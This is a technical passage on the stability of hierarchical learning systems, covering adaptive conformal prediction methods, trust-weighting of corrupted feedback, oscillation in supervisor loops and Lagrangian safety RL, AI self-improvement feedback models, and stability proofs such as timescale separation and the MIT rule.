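The best g depends on how fast conditions change, so another process, at level 2, can learn it. Gibbs and Candès (2022) built such a process in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* and called the result dynamically-tuned adaptive conformal inference (DtACI).

The method runs eight copies of the level-1 supervisor, with g doubling from 0.001 to 0.128. After each outcome, it finds the error level whose interval would have only just contained the outcome, and penalises each copy according to how far its own level was from that one. For a target of one miss in ten, the penalty per unit of distance is nine times as large when the interval was too narrow as when it was too wide. The method multiplies each copy's weight by e^(−η × penalty), then redistributes a small share σ of the total weight equally so that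 every copy keeps some weight. The error level it uses is the weighted average of the eight copies' levels.

This replaces one unknown setting, g, with two, η and σ. Sutton's IDBD had a similar difficulty, because its own learning rate θ depended on the units of measurement. An error level is a share between 0 and 1 whatever the units, so η does not have this problem. Gibbs and Candès derived fixed values for both settings from the length of time over which the supervisor should perform well, and found that the same choice worked across their tests.

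In one simulation, the average of the data shifted by small amounts for the first third of the run, then by much larger amounts, then by small amounts again. DtACI raised its average g soon after the large shifts began and lowered it when they ended. AgACI, an earlier method that also mixes several values of g, gives old results about as much weight as recent ones. It raised g late and never lowered it. When conditions did not change, DtACI did slightly worse than AgACI because its smallest g is not zero, so its level keeps moving a little.

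With the extra level, the long-run miss rate can in theory differ from the target if η and σ stay constant, though Gibbs and Candès found the difference too small to matter in practice. Letting both settings shrink to zero makes the long-run rate match the target exactly again, but level 2 then reacts more and more slowly. The extra level also gives DtACI a guaranteed limit, over every stretch of a chosen length, on how far it falls behind the best sequence of levels. This limit is looser when the best level moves more.

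### Adjusting the width directly

Adaptive conformal inference produces infinite intervals because it adjusts a share that can fall below 0. Angelopoulos and colleagues adjust the interval's width directly. Their simplest supervisor widens the interval by a fixed amount after a miss and narrows it by a ninth of that amount after a hit. The average miss rate still approaches the target, provided the errors have some upper limit, even an unknown one. The step size is in cases rather than shares, so they set it to a tenth of the largest recent error.

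They then add two terms, following the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers common in industry. The integral term tracks how far the total number of misses is above or below the expected number, and corrects more sharply as that gap grows. The derivative term is a second forecasting model, called a scorecaster, which predicts how large the next error will be. Near the end of one long series, the coverage began to swing because the integral term counts the whole history, so the total can be on target even when coverage in recent weeks is off.

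The scorecaster helps when errors follow a pattern. During the winter wave of 2020–21, COVID-19 deaths in California fell outside the official combined forecast's intervals in eight weeks out of ten, although the intervals should have covered 80 per cent of outcomes. With the PID supervisor, deaths fell outside the intervals in three weeks out of ten. The scorecaster had learned from errors in other states, which the wave reached at about the same time. When the errors contain no pattern, a scorecaster only adds noise and can make the intervals wider and less stable.

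Work from 2026 concentrates on width. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, write that "coverage alone is a meaningless metric" and compare several methods on American Express share prices, with a target coverage of 95 per cent:

| Method | Coverage | Longest run of misses | Average width | Width at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
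| DtACI | 95.6% | 6 days | infinite | infinite |
| UP-OCP, their new method | 93.2% | 4 days | 14.8 | 32.3 |
| KT, an earlier betting method | 92.0% | 15 days | 16.9 | 32.5 |
| SF-OGD, tuned in hindsight | 94.8% | 3 days | 16.4 | 32.3 |

DtACI and SF-OGD came closest to the target, but at least a tenth of DtACI's intervals were infinite. So adding a level that tunes g did not remove the fault in the level below.

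UP-OCP has no step size to tune. It treats calibration as a series of bets on whether the next outcome will be a miss, and widens the interval as its winnings and the past miss rate grow. Apart from a small correction that fades with time, its formula gives an empty interval whenever the miss rate so far is at or below the target, which helps explain why its coverage fell short of 95 per cent. Empty intervals also count as zero width in the average, which makes any method that produces them look better than it is.

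In *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) put another level above 343 PID supervisors that share one forecaster but have different settings. In one simulation, all 343 had coverage between 90.1 and 90.9 per cent, but the widths of their intervals differed considerably, so the wholesaler could not have used coverage to choose among them. The new level, PID-Expert, gives more weight to supervisors with narrow intervals and few misses. A separate process raises the penalty for misses whenever the combined interval misses, and lowers it after a hit.

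In four simulated settings, PID-Expert's intervals were about 2 per cent narrower than those of a single PID supervisor with standard settings, with coverage still close to 90 per cent. However, its coverage fell further after abrupt changes. In the simulation with sudden jumps, its lowest coverage over any 500 observations averaged 87.3 per cent, against 88.8 for the single supervisor. Because PID-Expert adds two processes above the PID supervisors, the guarantee on its average miss rate also needs an extra assumption, that misses become rarer than the target once the penalty is high enough.

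### Judging the feedback itself

All these supervisors calibrate the forecaster to the recorded orders, even when empty shelves have kept those orders below actual demand. Correcting the forecaster's trust in feedback requires a supervisor that sets how much each observation should count.

*Learning to Trust Experience* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where nobody labels the bad observations. Each experience is either reliable or systematically misleading, but the learner cannot see which, because a single misleading experience may look exactly like a rare true one. The learner's beliefs also affect its actions, which in turn affect the evidence it collects later. If a wholesaler's program wrongly concludes that promotions reduce sales, the wholesaler will stop running them, and the program will get no further evidence to correct its mistake.

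Their Monitor-Trust-Regulator framework divides the supervisor into three parts:

- The monitor records how the learner changes over a recent window: how far its choices drift from one update to the next, whether it keeps preferring the same action, and how much its uncertainty fluctuates.
- The trust estimator turns these measurements into a weight w between 0 and 1 for each experience.
- The regulator multiplies the learner's correction by that weight.

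If θ stands for the learner's parameters, η for its learning rate and ∇L(u) for the gradient of the loss on experience u, the update becomes

θ ← θ − η w(u) ∇L(u)

An experience with a weight of 0.2 therefore produces a fifth of the usual correction. The weight can still be revised, so an early misjudgement need not exclude an experience permanently.

Trust has to change more slowly than the learner. In the reinforcement-learning version, the monitor covers the last 50 updates, and every 1,000 steps the trust estimator sorts the measurements into two clusters. Each experience is weighted by the probability that it belongs to the more stable cluster. Zhang and colleagues varied the interval between estimator updates and found that updating too often made the weighting unstable, because trust followed the learner's short-term fluctuations, while updating too rarely made trust lag behind real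 changes in the feedback.

### Tests with corrupted rewards

The main test compared ordinary PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, with a trust-weighted version on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Each version trained five times for 300,000 steps, with a 30 per cent chance that a random value replaced the true reward. Ordinary PPO averaged a score of 805, with a standard deviation of 137 between runs and a worst result of 383. The trust-weighted version averaged 854, with a standard deviation of 103 and a worst result of 634.

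With only five runs each, the 50-point difference between the averages is smaller than its standard error of about 77. The improvement in the worst case is more striking but comes from very few runs. Stronger evidence comes from a second test, in which the experimenters corrupted rewards only when the runner was in certain states. The average rose from 1,054 to 1,914, with standard deviations below 200. All these comparisons use unmodified PPO as the baseline, so they do not show whether a simpler remedy, such as a different learning rate, would have done as well.

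A simpler monitor that used only the drift in the learner's choices gave steadier results. Its average score was slightly lower, at 837, but the standard deviation was 78 and the worst result was 711. PPO trains a policy, which chooses actions, and a separate estimate of future reward. Training worked best when the supervisor weighted only the policy's updates, and became unstable when it weighted the updates to both.

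Zhang and colleagues also tracked the trust weight. When random values replaced some rewards in the middle of training, trust fell, stayed down until the corruption ended, and then recovered. When they added zero-mean noise to every reward, trust rose gradually to a moderate or high level. This is the right response, since noisy but unbiased feedback is still worth learning from. In a third run, they reversed the sign of every reward for the first 30 per cent of training. Trust was low at first and recovered once the true rewards returned.

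### When accuracy recovers

A learner can regain good performance while keeping a false belief. Suppose the program learned from the wholesaler's faulty records that promotions reduce sales. If the records are then repaired and no promotions take place, its forecasts become accurate again and its intervals reach their target coverage. The false belief remains because nothing tests it, and the program will make a bad forecast for the next promotion.

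Zhang and colleagues looked for this in supervised learning by training a small network for 20,000 steps to sort labelled examples into ten classes. For the first 6,000 steps they labelled every 3 as an 8 and every 5 as a 6, and then they restored the correct labels. The network's final accuracy on clean data was about 98 per cent. They also tracked its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over the possible answers. Entropy fell quickly while the labels were wrong and did not rise after they were corrected. They interpret this as "epistemic lock-in", in which the network's answers recover but its internal beliefs stay distorted.

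The result does not establish that much. If the ten classes are about equally common, the two affected ones make up a fifth of the examples, so a network with 98 per cent accuracy must classify at least nine in ten of those correctly. A network that is usually right should also have low entropy. A better test would measure how much probability the network still assigns to an 8 when shown a 3, or how quickly it relearns the false labels compared with a network never trained on them.

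The experiment also used entropy as a warning signal, without letting it affect training. Entropy distinguished the false phase from the clean one with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the false phase came at the beginning of training, when any network is still uncertain. Entropy might separate the first 6,000 steps from later ones about as well in a network trained only on correct labels, so the score may reflect the stage of training as much as the quality of the labels.

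### Feedback that is consistently false

The framework assumes that bad feedback leaves traces in how the learner changes. Random corruption plausibly does, because false rewards contradict one another and keep pushing the learner's updates in different directions, but consistently false feedback may not leave any.

Suppose there are two versions of the runner. In one, the designers want it to run forwards, and the rewards are correct. In the other, they want it to run backwards, but a fault reverses the sign of every reward, so both runners receive high rewards for going forwards. If they start from the same state with the same random numbers, they make the same updates, with the same drift and the same uncertainty. A monitor that reads only these signals must assign the same trust in both cases, which is wrong in one of them. A slower or more sophisticated monitor would not help, because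 its inputs would still be identical.

The run with reversed rewards seems to contradict this, since trust was low while the rewards were false. But a learner's choices change quickly at the start of training whatever the rewards, and trust also took time to build up in the run with unbiased noise. Showing how much of the low trust came from the reversal would require a run with correct rewards throughout. The label experiment fits the argument better, because the false labels followed a fixed rule and the network became as confident in them as it would have been in true ones.

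A monitor may detect that the rule behind the feedback has changed without being able to tell which rule was right. A learner that receives true labels first and false ones later also encounters a sudden contradiction, and it may well distrust the true labels. Zhang and colleagues therefore do not claim that internal signals are enough when those signals carry no information about reliability, and they leave open the question of when the signals do carry such information.

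Checking whether feedback is accurate requires evidence from outside that feedback. If a wholesaler's order system leaves out every fifth case, the learner's forecasts, intervals and trust weights can all adjust to the recorded figure, which is too low. Counting the cases that leave the warehouse over one week would reveal the error.

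## Why two levels of learning can oscillate

Suppose the wholesaler's count shows that 100 cases leave the warehouse each week, while the faulty order system records only 80. The forecaster has learned to predict 80. A supervisor can correct this by raising the forecaster's target while the forecast is below the count and lowering the target while the forecast is above it. The forecast may then settle at 100 or swing around it, depending on how strongly the supervisor adjusts the target and how old its information is.

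### A model with two equations

Let x be the forecast, u the target that the forecaster learns from, and x* the value the supervisor wants the forecast to reach, here 100. Writing x' and u' for next week's values, the two levels change as follows:

x' = x + a(u − x)

u' = u − b(x − x*)

Each week, the forecaster moves its forecast a fraction *a* of the way to its target. The supervisor moves the target, *u*, by *b* cases for every case of error in the forecast. If the supervisor had exact information about how the forecaster follows a target, it could set *u* to 100 and leave it there. In this model it lacks that information, so it has to evaluate its adjustments by their results.

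To find out when the forecast settles, write p for x − x* and q for u − x*. The equations become

p' = (1 − a)p + aq

q' = q − bp

Now look for patterns in which each week multiplies both p and q by the same number λ, called an eigenvalue. Replacing p' with λp and q' with λq, and then eliminating p and q, gives

(λ − 1)(λ − 1 + a) + ab = 0

λ = 1 − a/2 ± ½√(a² − 4ab)

For a between 0 and 1, the behavior depends on b. If b is at most a/4, both values of λ are real and between 0 and 1, so the errors shrink without oscillating. If b is larger, the square root contains a negative number and the eigenvalues are complex. Multiplying by a complex number rotates as well as rescales, so the forecast and the target both oscillate around 100. The size of the swings changes by a factor of √(1 − a + ab) each week. This factor is below 1 when b is below 1, so the swings die away. They stay the same size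 when b is 1 and grow when b is above 1.

The table shows the forecast when a is 0.2 and both the forecast and its target start at 80:

| Week | b = 0.05 | b = 0.5 | b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 5 | 81.6 | 95.5 | 114.0 |
| 10 | 85.3 | 112.1 | 100.5 |
| 15 | 89.0 | 102.0 | 82.0 |
| 20 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 129.8 |
| 25 | 94.6 | 99.3 | 71.3 |
| 30 | 96.3 | 104.3 | 112.4 |

With b at 0.05, exactly a/4, the target rises slowly enough for the forecast to follow it without overshooting. With b at 0.5, the target rises every week that the forecast is too low and falls only once the forecast is too high. The forecast passes 100 in week 6, but by then the target has reached 123, so the forecast keeps rising until week 10. The swings have a period of about 19.5 weeks, and each cycle is about 36 per cent as large as the one before. With b at 1.2, each overshoot causes a larger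 correction in the other direction. The period is about 13 weeks, and each cycle is about 29 per cent larger than the one before.

The limit of a/4 means a slow learner needs an even slower supervisor. Engineers often go further and use timescale separation, making the supervisor change so slowly that the process below has almost settled before the next change. But a small overshoot can be worth accepting if the forecast improves sooner. With b at 0.1, the forecast comes within five cases of 100 by week 15 and later overshoots by only about one case. With b at 0.05, it doesn't get that close until week 27.

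### When the supervisor sees old results

The supervisor in these equations already reacts slightly late, because it sets next week's target from this week's forecast. If it used next week's forecast instead, the limit on b for this learner would be 18 rather than 1. Above 18, the forecast would jump from one side of 100 to the other every week.

Suppose instead that the supervisor sees each forecast five weeks late. The equation for the eigenvalues becomes

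(λ − 1)(λ − 1 + a)λ⁵ + ab = 0

With a still at 0.2, the swings now grow when b exceeds about 0.19. At that limit, each cycle lasts about 40 weeks. A b of 0.5, which previously gave shrinking swings, is now well above the limit. The forecast still passes 100 in week 6, but the supervisor keeps seeing shortfalls and raising the target for another five weeks. The forecast climbs to about 156 before it starts to fall, so an initial error of 20 cases has produced one of about 56.

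Speeding up the learner hardly helps, because most of the delay is in the supervisor's information. Even a forecaster that reached its target in one week would raise the limit only from 0.19 to 0.24. Giving the supervisor more recent information, or having it make smaller corrections, would do more to prevent oscillation.

### Oscillation in learned penalties

Reinforcement learning has a close equivalent of this loop. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, a robot earns reward for reaching goals and incurs a cost for touching hazards, and the designer sets a limit on the cost. The base learner maximises the reward minus the weighted cost. A second process raises the weight while the cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below. This weight is a Lagrange multiplier, and its update has the same form as the supervisor's rule for u, except that it cannot fall below zero.

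In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) found that the cost oscillated or overshot in most of these tasks. In one example, the cost and the penalty weight oscillated a quarter of a cycle out of phase. The forecasting model has the same pattern, since the target peaks just as the forecast passes 100.

Their remedy was to make the penalty respond to the present error as well as to the accumulated total. In the forecasting model, this means adding c(x* − x) to the forecaster's target. For moderate values of c, the limit above which swings grow rises from 1 to 1 + c, and the limit below which there are no swings rises from a/4 to a(1 + c)²/4. With c at 1 and a at 0.2, the second limit rises from 0.05 to 0.2. The extra term works because it disappears as soon as the error does, whereas the accumulated correction remains. In the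 experiments, it removed most of the oscillation over a wide range of settings.

When Stooke and colleagues made the penalty weight accumulate faster, the cost swings became shorter, as the linear model predicts, but they also became smaller and eventually disappeared, which the model does not predict. This is probably because the experimenters rescaled the objective so that the penalty's share of it stayed between 0 and 1, while the target in the model can grow without limit. At the fastest setting, this share jumped between its extremes too quickly for the learner to follow. The cost looked steady even though the robot earned less reward, so monitoring the cost alone would not have revealed the problem.

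*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still warns that this kind of learning can oscillate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, blame the penalty's lag behind a policy that keeps changing. Their method estimates the disturbance and corrects for it, and tightens the cost limit gradually instead of imposing it at once. With PPO as the base learner, two tasks gave these rates of violating the cost limit during training:

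| Way of setting the penalty | CarPush | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated error only | 68% | 81% |
| With terms for the present error and its rate of change | 62% | 72% |
| With disturbance estimate and gradual limit | 42% | 47% |

The standard deviations are between 11 and 25 percentage points, so the differences are less certain than they appear from the averages. In a separate test on RacecarGoal, removing the gradual limit raised the violation rate from 33 to 65 per cent, and removing the disturbance estimate raised it to 54 per cent. Much of the improvement therefore came from requiring less correction at the start.

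### Verdicts by majority vote

Some supervisors return only a verdict, such as "too high" or "too low", because they cannot measure the error. Taking a majority vote over many verdicts makes the result more accurate but also raises the loop gain.

McCaul (2026), in *The Phases of Hierarchy*, models this with a population that votes on a mandate, such as a policy target. Let θ be the mandate and x the resulting state of affairs, with zero as the baseline for both. Between votes, the mandate stays fixed and the state moves towards Sθ with relaxation time τ. After an interval T, each of N voters compares the state with the result they expected, Bθ, where B is larger than S. The larger the mismatch, the more likely each voter is to vote in its direction. The majority then moves the mandate up or down by a fixed step α.

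Suppose the mismatch gives each voter a 52 per cent chance of voting "up". A majority of 51 independent voters will choose "up" about 61 per cent of the time, and a majority of 249 about 74 per cent. The larger electorate therefore responds more strongly to the same small mismatch. If β measures each voter's sensitivity, the loop gain is approximately

K = αβ√(2N/π)

Four times as many voters therefore double the gain. The loop becomes unstable when K exceeds

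K_c = 2(1 + r) / ((1 + r)B − (1 − r)S), where r = e^(−T/τ)

The quantity r is the share of an old displacement that remains at the next vote. When B = 1 and S = 0.5, the critical gain is 2 for very short intervals, 2.60 when the interval equals the relaxation time, and 4 for very long intervals.

Suppose the mandate alternates between +1 and −1, so each vote has to change it by 2. If votes follow one another too quickly for the state to move, the mismatch is 1 and a gain of 2 is enough to reverse the mandate. If the state has time to settle between votes, it moves half a unit towards what the voters expected, so the mismatch is 0.5 and a reversal requires a gain of 4. Because the gain grows with the square root of N, the number of voters, the long interval allows four times as many voters as the short one.

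McCaul simulated the loop with B at 1.2, S at 0.4, α at 0.35, β at 0.6 and an interval equal to the relaxation time. These values give a critical gain of about 1.97. A disturbance died away with 51 voters, where the gain was about 1.2, but with 249 voters the gain was about 2.6 and the mandate ended up reversing at every vote. Instability first appeared at 139 voters. The swings cannot grow indefinitely, because no vote can move the mandate by more than α.

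A panel of AI judges that votes to raise or lower a learner's target would form a similar loop. This is an inference, since McCaul did not simulate such a panel. If it holds, adding judges without reducing the step could destabilise the loop even as the panel's verdicts became more accurate. A designer could shrink the step in proportion to 1/√N, or replace the majority vote with the average vote, whose expected response does not grow with N. Judges that share a language model may also share mistakes, but this would not necessarily limit the gain. McCaul shows that the gain still grows with √N if all voters copy one common vote a fixed share of the time and otherwise vote independently. The comparison does not apply to judges that only accept or reject a proposed change, because a rejection leaves the learner where it was instead of pushing it the other way.

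### What extra layers cost

Adding layers between the voters and the mandate can modestly lower the gain. In one arrangement, small groups vote first and their verdicts go into further rounds of voting. A group of three amplifies a small bias by 1.5, so two rounds among nine voters amplify it by 2.25, compared with about 2.46 for a single vote by all nine. In McCaul's simulations, instability first appeared at 139 voters with one round, 183 with two, 243 with three and 351 with four. The gain still grows with the population, so adding rounds only raises the number of voters at which instability begins.

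Layers stabilise the system more effectively if they pass on a weakened signal without holding another vote. If each layer passes on 80 per cent of the signal it receives, every added layer cuts the gain by a fifth, and the number of layers needed for stability grows only with the logarithm of N. But the layers also weaken corrections the system needs, and each may take time to respond.

McCaul works through the example of an electorate with 301 voters, counting the vote itself as the first layer. Stability requires at least three layers. If a signal takes one interval per layer and must arrive within four intervals, a hierarchy with five or more layers is stable but too slow to be useful, however strong the signal. That leaves three or four layers, and with four, a correction arrives at about half its original strength.

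This calculation tests stability and delivery separately. When the delay is inside the feedback loop, comparing the gain with K_c is not enough to establish stability. In another of McCaul's examples, with 10,000 voters, each layer both weakened the signal and delayed it by one interval. Errors still grew with eight layers but died away with nine.

### Feedback that reinforces change

In all these loops, the supervisor acts to reduce an error. Self-improvement can also contain a loop that amplifies change, when a better AI system helps researchers build its successor. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) asks under what conditions a small gain in capability grows through such a loop.

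The model follows a small lead over the expected path of capability. If v is the speed of progress along that path, the lead changes at the rate

v × (g × lead one delay ago − σ × lead now)

Here g measures how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later research, including only the share of the potential gain that survives evaluation, training and deployment, and σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Burtsev combines them in a reproduction number, R = g/σ. A small lead grows if R is above 1 and fades if it is below.

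The delay slows this growth or decay but does not move the threshold from R = 1, because the lead is constant there and its old value equals its present value. A late correction to a forecast, by contrast, can arrive after the error has changed sign. The delay also limits growth to a factor of R per delay period, however fast research becomes. With R at 1.5 and a delay of half a year, a small lead can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year.

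Instability here means growth without the repeated reversals seen in the forecasting model. The growth may be temporary, because σ can rise until R falls below 1 again. More staff or computing power can raise v without changing R, so fast progress is not evidence that R is above 1.

Burtsev illustrates this with capability thresholds for artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, set at 50 and 80 per cent of the way to a fixed limit. Without feedback, the model takes 72 years to get from the first to the second. Weak feedback shortens this to about 53 years, even though R never reaches 1, and the strongest feedback tested shortens it to less than half a year. These times are not forecasts, because although Burtsev bases the timescale without feedback on expert surveys, the strength of the feedback, the half-year delay and the rate at which research gets harder are chosen for illustration.

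The model also assumes that one number can describe capability and that g is never negative. It represents an evaluator only by the share of gains that survives, so it cannot represent a supervisor that reacts to each gain by holding the next system back. Such a supervisor could make g negative, and if the reaction were stronger than σ, a long enough delay would produce growing oscillations.

### Telling oscillation from noise

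Random changes that accumulate can produce smooth waves with no regular period, so a few rises and falls in a record of forecasts or penalty weights are not enough to show that the loop is oscillating.

Random variation can look periodic, a problem astronomers have studied in quasars, very bright galactic centres whose light varies irregularly. One team searched 243,486 quasars and reported a period of 5.2 years in one of them, PG 1302–102, based on about ten years of data. Vaughan, Uttley and colleagues (2016) found in *False periodicities in quasar time-domain surveys* that a simple random process explained that quasar's survey data far better than a regular wave did. They then generated 100,000 artificial records from each of two random processes. Between one and two records per thousand passed their test for periodicity, and most of these contained only 1.5 to 2.5 apparent cycles. A laboratory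 that searches thousands of training runs for oscillation should expect similar false alarms.

A standard check for oscillation is the autocorrelation, which compares a record with a copy of itself shifted in time and should peak when the shift equals the period. But *Detection of periodic signals in AGN red noise light curves* (2021) found that random records also produce strong peaks, particularly at periods longer than about a third of the record. Convincing evidence of oscillation therefore requires many cycles and a comparison with simulated noise that varies on similar timescales.

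Repeated disturbances can also keep a stable loop oscillating. Ecologists call this a quasi-cycle. *Beyond diagonal noise* credits McKane and Newman with showing that random births and deaths can make predator and prey numbers fluctuate at a characteristic frequency even though their equilibrium is stable. Similarly, *Complex multiannual cycles of Mycoplasma pneumoniae* found that a single disturbance to a simulated epidemic could start a temporary five-year cycle.

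The forecasting model with b at 0.5 would produce a quasi-cycle if demand were noisy. Autocorrelation helps distinguish a quasi-cycle from a self-sustaining oscillation because the quasi-cycle loses its rhythm sooner, as *Emergent Oscillations in Networks of Stochastic Spiking Neurons* found in simulated nerve cells. The forecaster's autocorrelation would be a little over a third after one cycle and about 0.13 after two. Reducing the noise is another test, since this shrinks a quasi-cycle but not a self-sustaining oscillation.

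An experimenter who can change the supervisor can test more directly whether the loop causes the oscillation. Freezing the target stops any oscillation that depends on the loop, but not a seasonal cycle in demand. Halving b from 0.5 to 0.25 should lengthen the loop's period from about 19.5 weeks to 29, but would not change the period of a seasonal cycle. The quarter-cycle gap between the forecast and its target is weaker evidence, because a seasonal swing would produce about the same gap. The target rises whenever the forecast is below 100 and falls whenever it is above, so it would peak about a quarter of a cycle before the forecast in either case.

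The size of the fluctuations does not show where the stability limit is. When McCaul replaced the expected verdict with randomly sampled votes, the mismatch persisted even in electorates too small to be unstable. He proposes measuring how strongly the mandate responds to a small mismatch, which gives the gain, and how quickly the state relaxes between votes, which gives the critical gain. The ratio of the two shows how close the loop is to instability. McCaul suggests trying this on inflation forecasts but leaves the test to later work.

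## Methods for proving that a hierarchy is stable

The wholesaler's forecasting model has exact stability limits because both of its levels follow simple equations with known rates. Designers of neural networks and language-model agents rarely have such equations, so they need proofs that require less information. One method uses a large difference in speed between the levels, another uses a quantity that always decreases, and a third uses limits on how strongly each level reacts to the other.

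### Timescale separation

Timescale separation splits a two-level problem into two simpler ones. The analyst first freezes the supervisor and checks that the learner settles, then assumes the learner has always already settled and checks that the supervisor settles too.

In the wholesaler's model, the forecaster closes a fraction a of the gap to its target each week, and the supervisor moves the target u by b cases for every case of forecast error. If the target stays still, the forecast approaches it for any a between 0 and 1. Setting the forecast equal to the target in the supervisor's equation gives

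u' = u − b(u − 100)

so the target's error shrinks by a fraction b each week. With a at 0.2 and b at 0.01, this predicts a fall of 1 per cent a week, and the exact long-run figure is 1.06 per cent. But the simplified equation also predicts stability for every b below 2, whereas the swings in the full model start to grow at 1. The method is reliable only when the supervisor really is much slower than the learner.

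Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analysed this arrangement for processes that learn from noisy feedback. Let x be the fast quantity and y the slow one:

x ← x + α(h(x, y) + noise)

y ← y + β(g(x, y) + noise)

Here h and g are the average corrections, and α and β are learning rates that change from step to step. The standard theorem places three conditions on the rates:

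- The sum of each rate over all steps is infinite, so neither process can run out of movement before it arrives.
- The sum of the squared rates is finite, so the effect of the noise dies out.
- The ratio β/α tends to zero, so the supervisor becomes ever slower relative to the learner.

At step n, rates of 1/n^0.6 for the learner and 1/n for the supervisor meet all three conditions. The supervisor's rate is about 6 per cent of the learner's at step 1,000 and 0.4 per cent at step 1,000,000.

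The theorem also needs assumptions about the processes themselves. For every fixed y, the fast process must have a single resting point that it reaches from any start, and this point must move gradually as y changes. Once the fast process has settled, the slow one must also have a single resting point that it reaches from any start. The noise must average zero and have limited variance, and x and y must stay bounded. Under these conditions, both processes converge with probability 1.

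Assuming that x and y stay finite comes close to assuming the conclusion. *A stability criterion for two timescale stochastic approximation schemes* gave the first general conditions that guarantee they stay finite for two levels, and Deb and Bhatnagar (2021), in *N-Timescale Stochastic Approximation*, extended them to any number of levels. Their test checks that every level returns from very large values, where only the largest terms matter. Each level must also settle when the slower levels are held fixed and the faster ones have settled. One of their examples resembles the Safety Gym robots with a limit on cost. The estimate of future reward changes fastest, the policy more slowly, and the penalty weight slowest.

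These theorems are poorly suited to a system that has to keep learning. If the wholesaler's learning rates shrank to zero, the forecaster could not follow demand that keeps drifting. With constant rates, the noise persists, so the forecast and its target can at best stay near their resting points. Neural networks also tend to have many resting points. *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales* (Borkar, 2024) covers systems in which either level fails to settle at a single point, but its result describes the range of long-run behaviour and does not guarantee one outcome.

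### The MIT rule as a test case

The MIT rule, the early method for tuning aircraft controllers, shows how timescale separation can miss an instability. Suppose the rule has to find the right gain for a plant, which is the engineers' word for the system under control. This plant behaves like a damped weight on a spring. Engineers write it as 1/(s² + ds + k), where d is the damping and k the stiffness. A command r passes through an adjustable gain θ into the plant, and a reference model supplies the desired output m. The MIT rule then changes θ at the rate

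−γm(output − m)

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. If the command is constant, m settles to a constant too, and the three constants combine into a total adaptation gain μ = γmr. Small disturbances then grow or shrink at rates s that solve

s³ + ds² + ks + μ = 0

The Routh–Hurwitz criterion, a standard test for cubic equations, shows that every disturbance dies away if and only if μ lies between 0 and dk. When μ is above dk, the output and the gain oscillate with growing amplitude.

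Timescale separation misses this limit because it assumes that the supervisor is much slower than the plant, which is false when μ is large. With θ frozen, the plant settles at an output of θr/k. Substituting this output into the rule makes the error in θ shrink at the rate μ/k, which implies stability for every positive μ. At the actual stability limit, however, this predicted rate is twice d/2, the rate at which a lightly damped plant's own vibrations die away.

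The limit is easy to cross by accident because μ grows with the square of the command. When d and k are both 1, the limit is also 1. If a command of 1 produces a total gain of 0.4, a command of 2 produces 1.6, so an aircraft could pass its tests with gentle commands and become unstable with a sharper one. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, lists the unpredictable failure of the MIT rule as one reason some practitioners distrusted adaptive control. Dividing each correction by the square of the signal removes the dependence on the command's size.

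Slowing the supervisor down does not always make the hierarchy stable. *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation* (Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly, 1985) showed that a parameter can drift away even when the adaptation gain is arbitrarily small. In the same plant with d and k equal to 1, a command that oscillates faster than 1 radian per second reaches the output more than a quarter of a cycle late. A rule that multiplies the error by the command then tends to get the error's sign wrong and, on average, adjusts θ in the wrong direction.

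A command with several frequencies can therefore help or harm stability, depending on how its energy is divided among them. The criterion of Kokotovic and colleagues adds up the real part of the plant's response at each frequency, weighted by the command's energy there. For this plant, the real part is 0.92 at 0.5 radians per second and −0.23 at 2. A command that mixes these two frequencies makes slow adaptation unstable if the faster component has more than twice the amplitude of the slower one. Timescale separation still holds in this case, since the plant settles into a steady response, but the slow level is unstable on its own. A designer who knows the harmful frequencies can filter them out before they reach the adaptation rule.

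### The cost of depth

Even when timescale separation works, each added level has to be slower than the one below. If every supervisor takes ten times as long between updates as the level it supervises, the fourth supervisor is 10,000 times slower than the learner. If the wholesaler's forecaster updates weekly, its fourth supervisor updates about once every 192 years. For a software agent that learns every minute, the fourth supervisor would update about once a week, but it would still need many weeks to learn anything from the results.

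Extra levels can also require more data. Zeng and Doan (2024), in *Accelerated Multi-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, report that the known guarantees for N coupled levels need a number of samples proportional to ε^(−(N+1)/2) to reach an error of ε. The table applies this to an error of 0.01, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, and combines it with the tenfold slowdown:

| Hierarchy | Time between updates at the top | Samples, standard method | Samples, accelerated method |
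|---|---|---|---|
| Learner alone | 1 minute | 100 | 100 |
| One supervisor | 10 minutes | 1,000 | 100 |
| Two supervisors | 1 hour 40 minutes | 10,000 | 100 |
| Three supervisors | 16 hours 40 minutes | 100,000 | 100 |
| Four supervisors | about 7 days | 1,000,000 | 100 |

In the standard method, noise in one level's latest value immediately enters every other level's next update. Zeng and Doan's accelerated method averages each level's recent corrections before applying them. This reduces the noise that passes between levels and allows larger steps, so the power of ε no longer depends on the number of levels. The constants may still grow with depth, and the proof requires strong monotonicity, which roughly means that each level's corrections pull it towards its solution at least in proportion to its distance from that solution.

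The standard method may also converge faster than its guarantees suggest. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) says that the theory of how fast such hierarchies converge is fragmented, and that nobody knows whether the existing bounds are tight.

### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function assigns each state of a system a number that behaves like stored energy. The number is zero at the fixed point, positive everywhere else, and grows with distance from that point. If every step reduces it by at least a set fraction, disturbances die away. If it never rises but can stay level, disturbances remain small but may persist.

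According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, the instability of the MIT rule led engineers to adopt this method from the 1960s onwards. They note that, in hindsight, the rule used only part of a Lyapunov function. It adjusts a parameter to reduce the output error but ignores how far the parameter is from its correct value, so that distance can grow while the output error shrinks.

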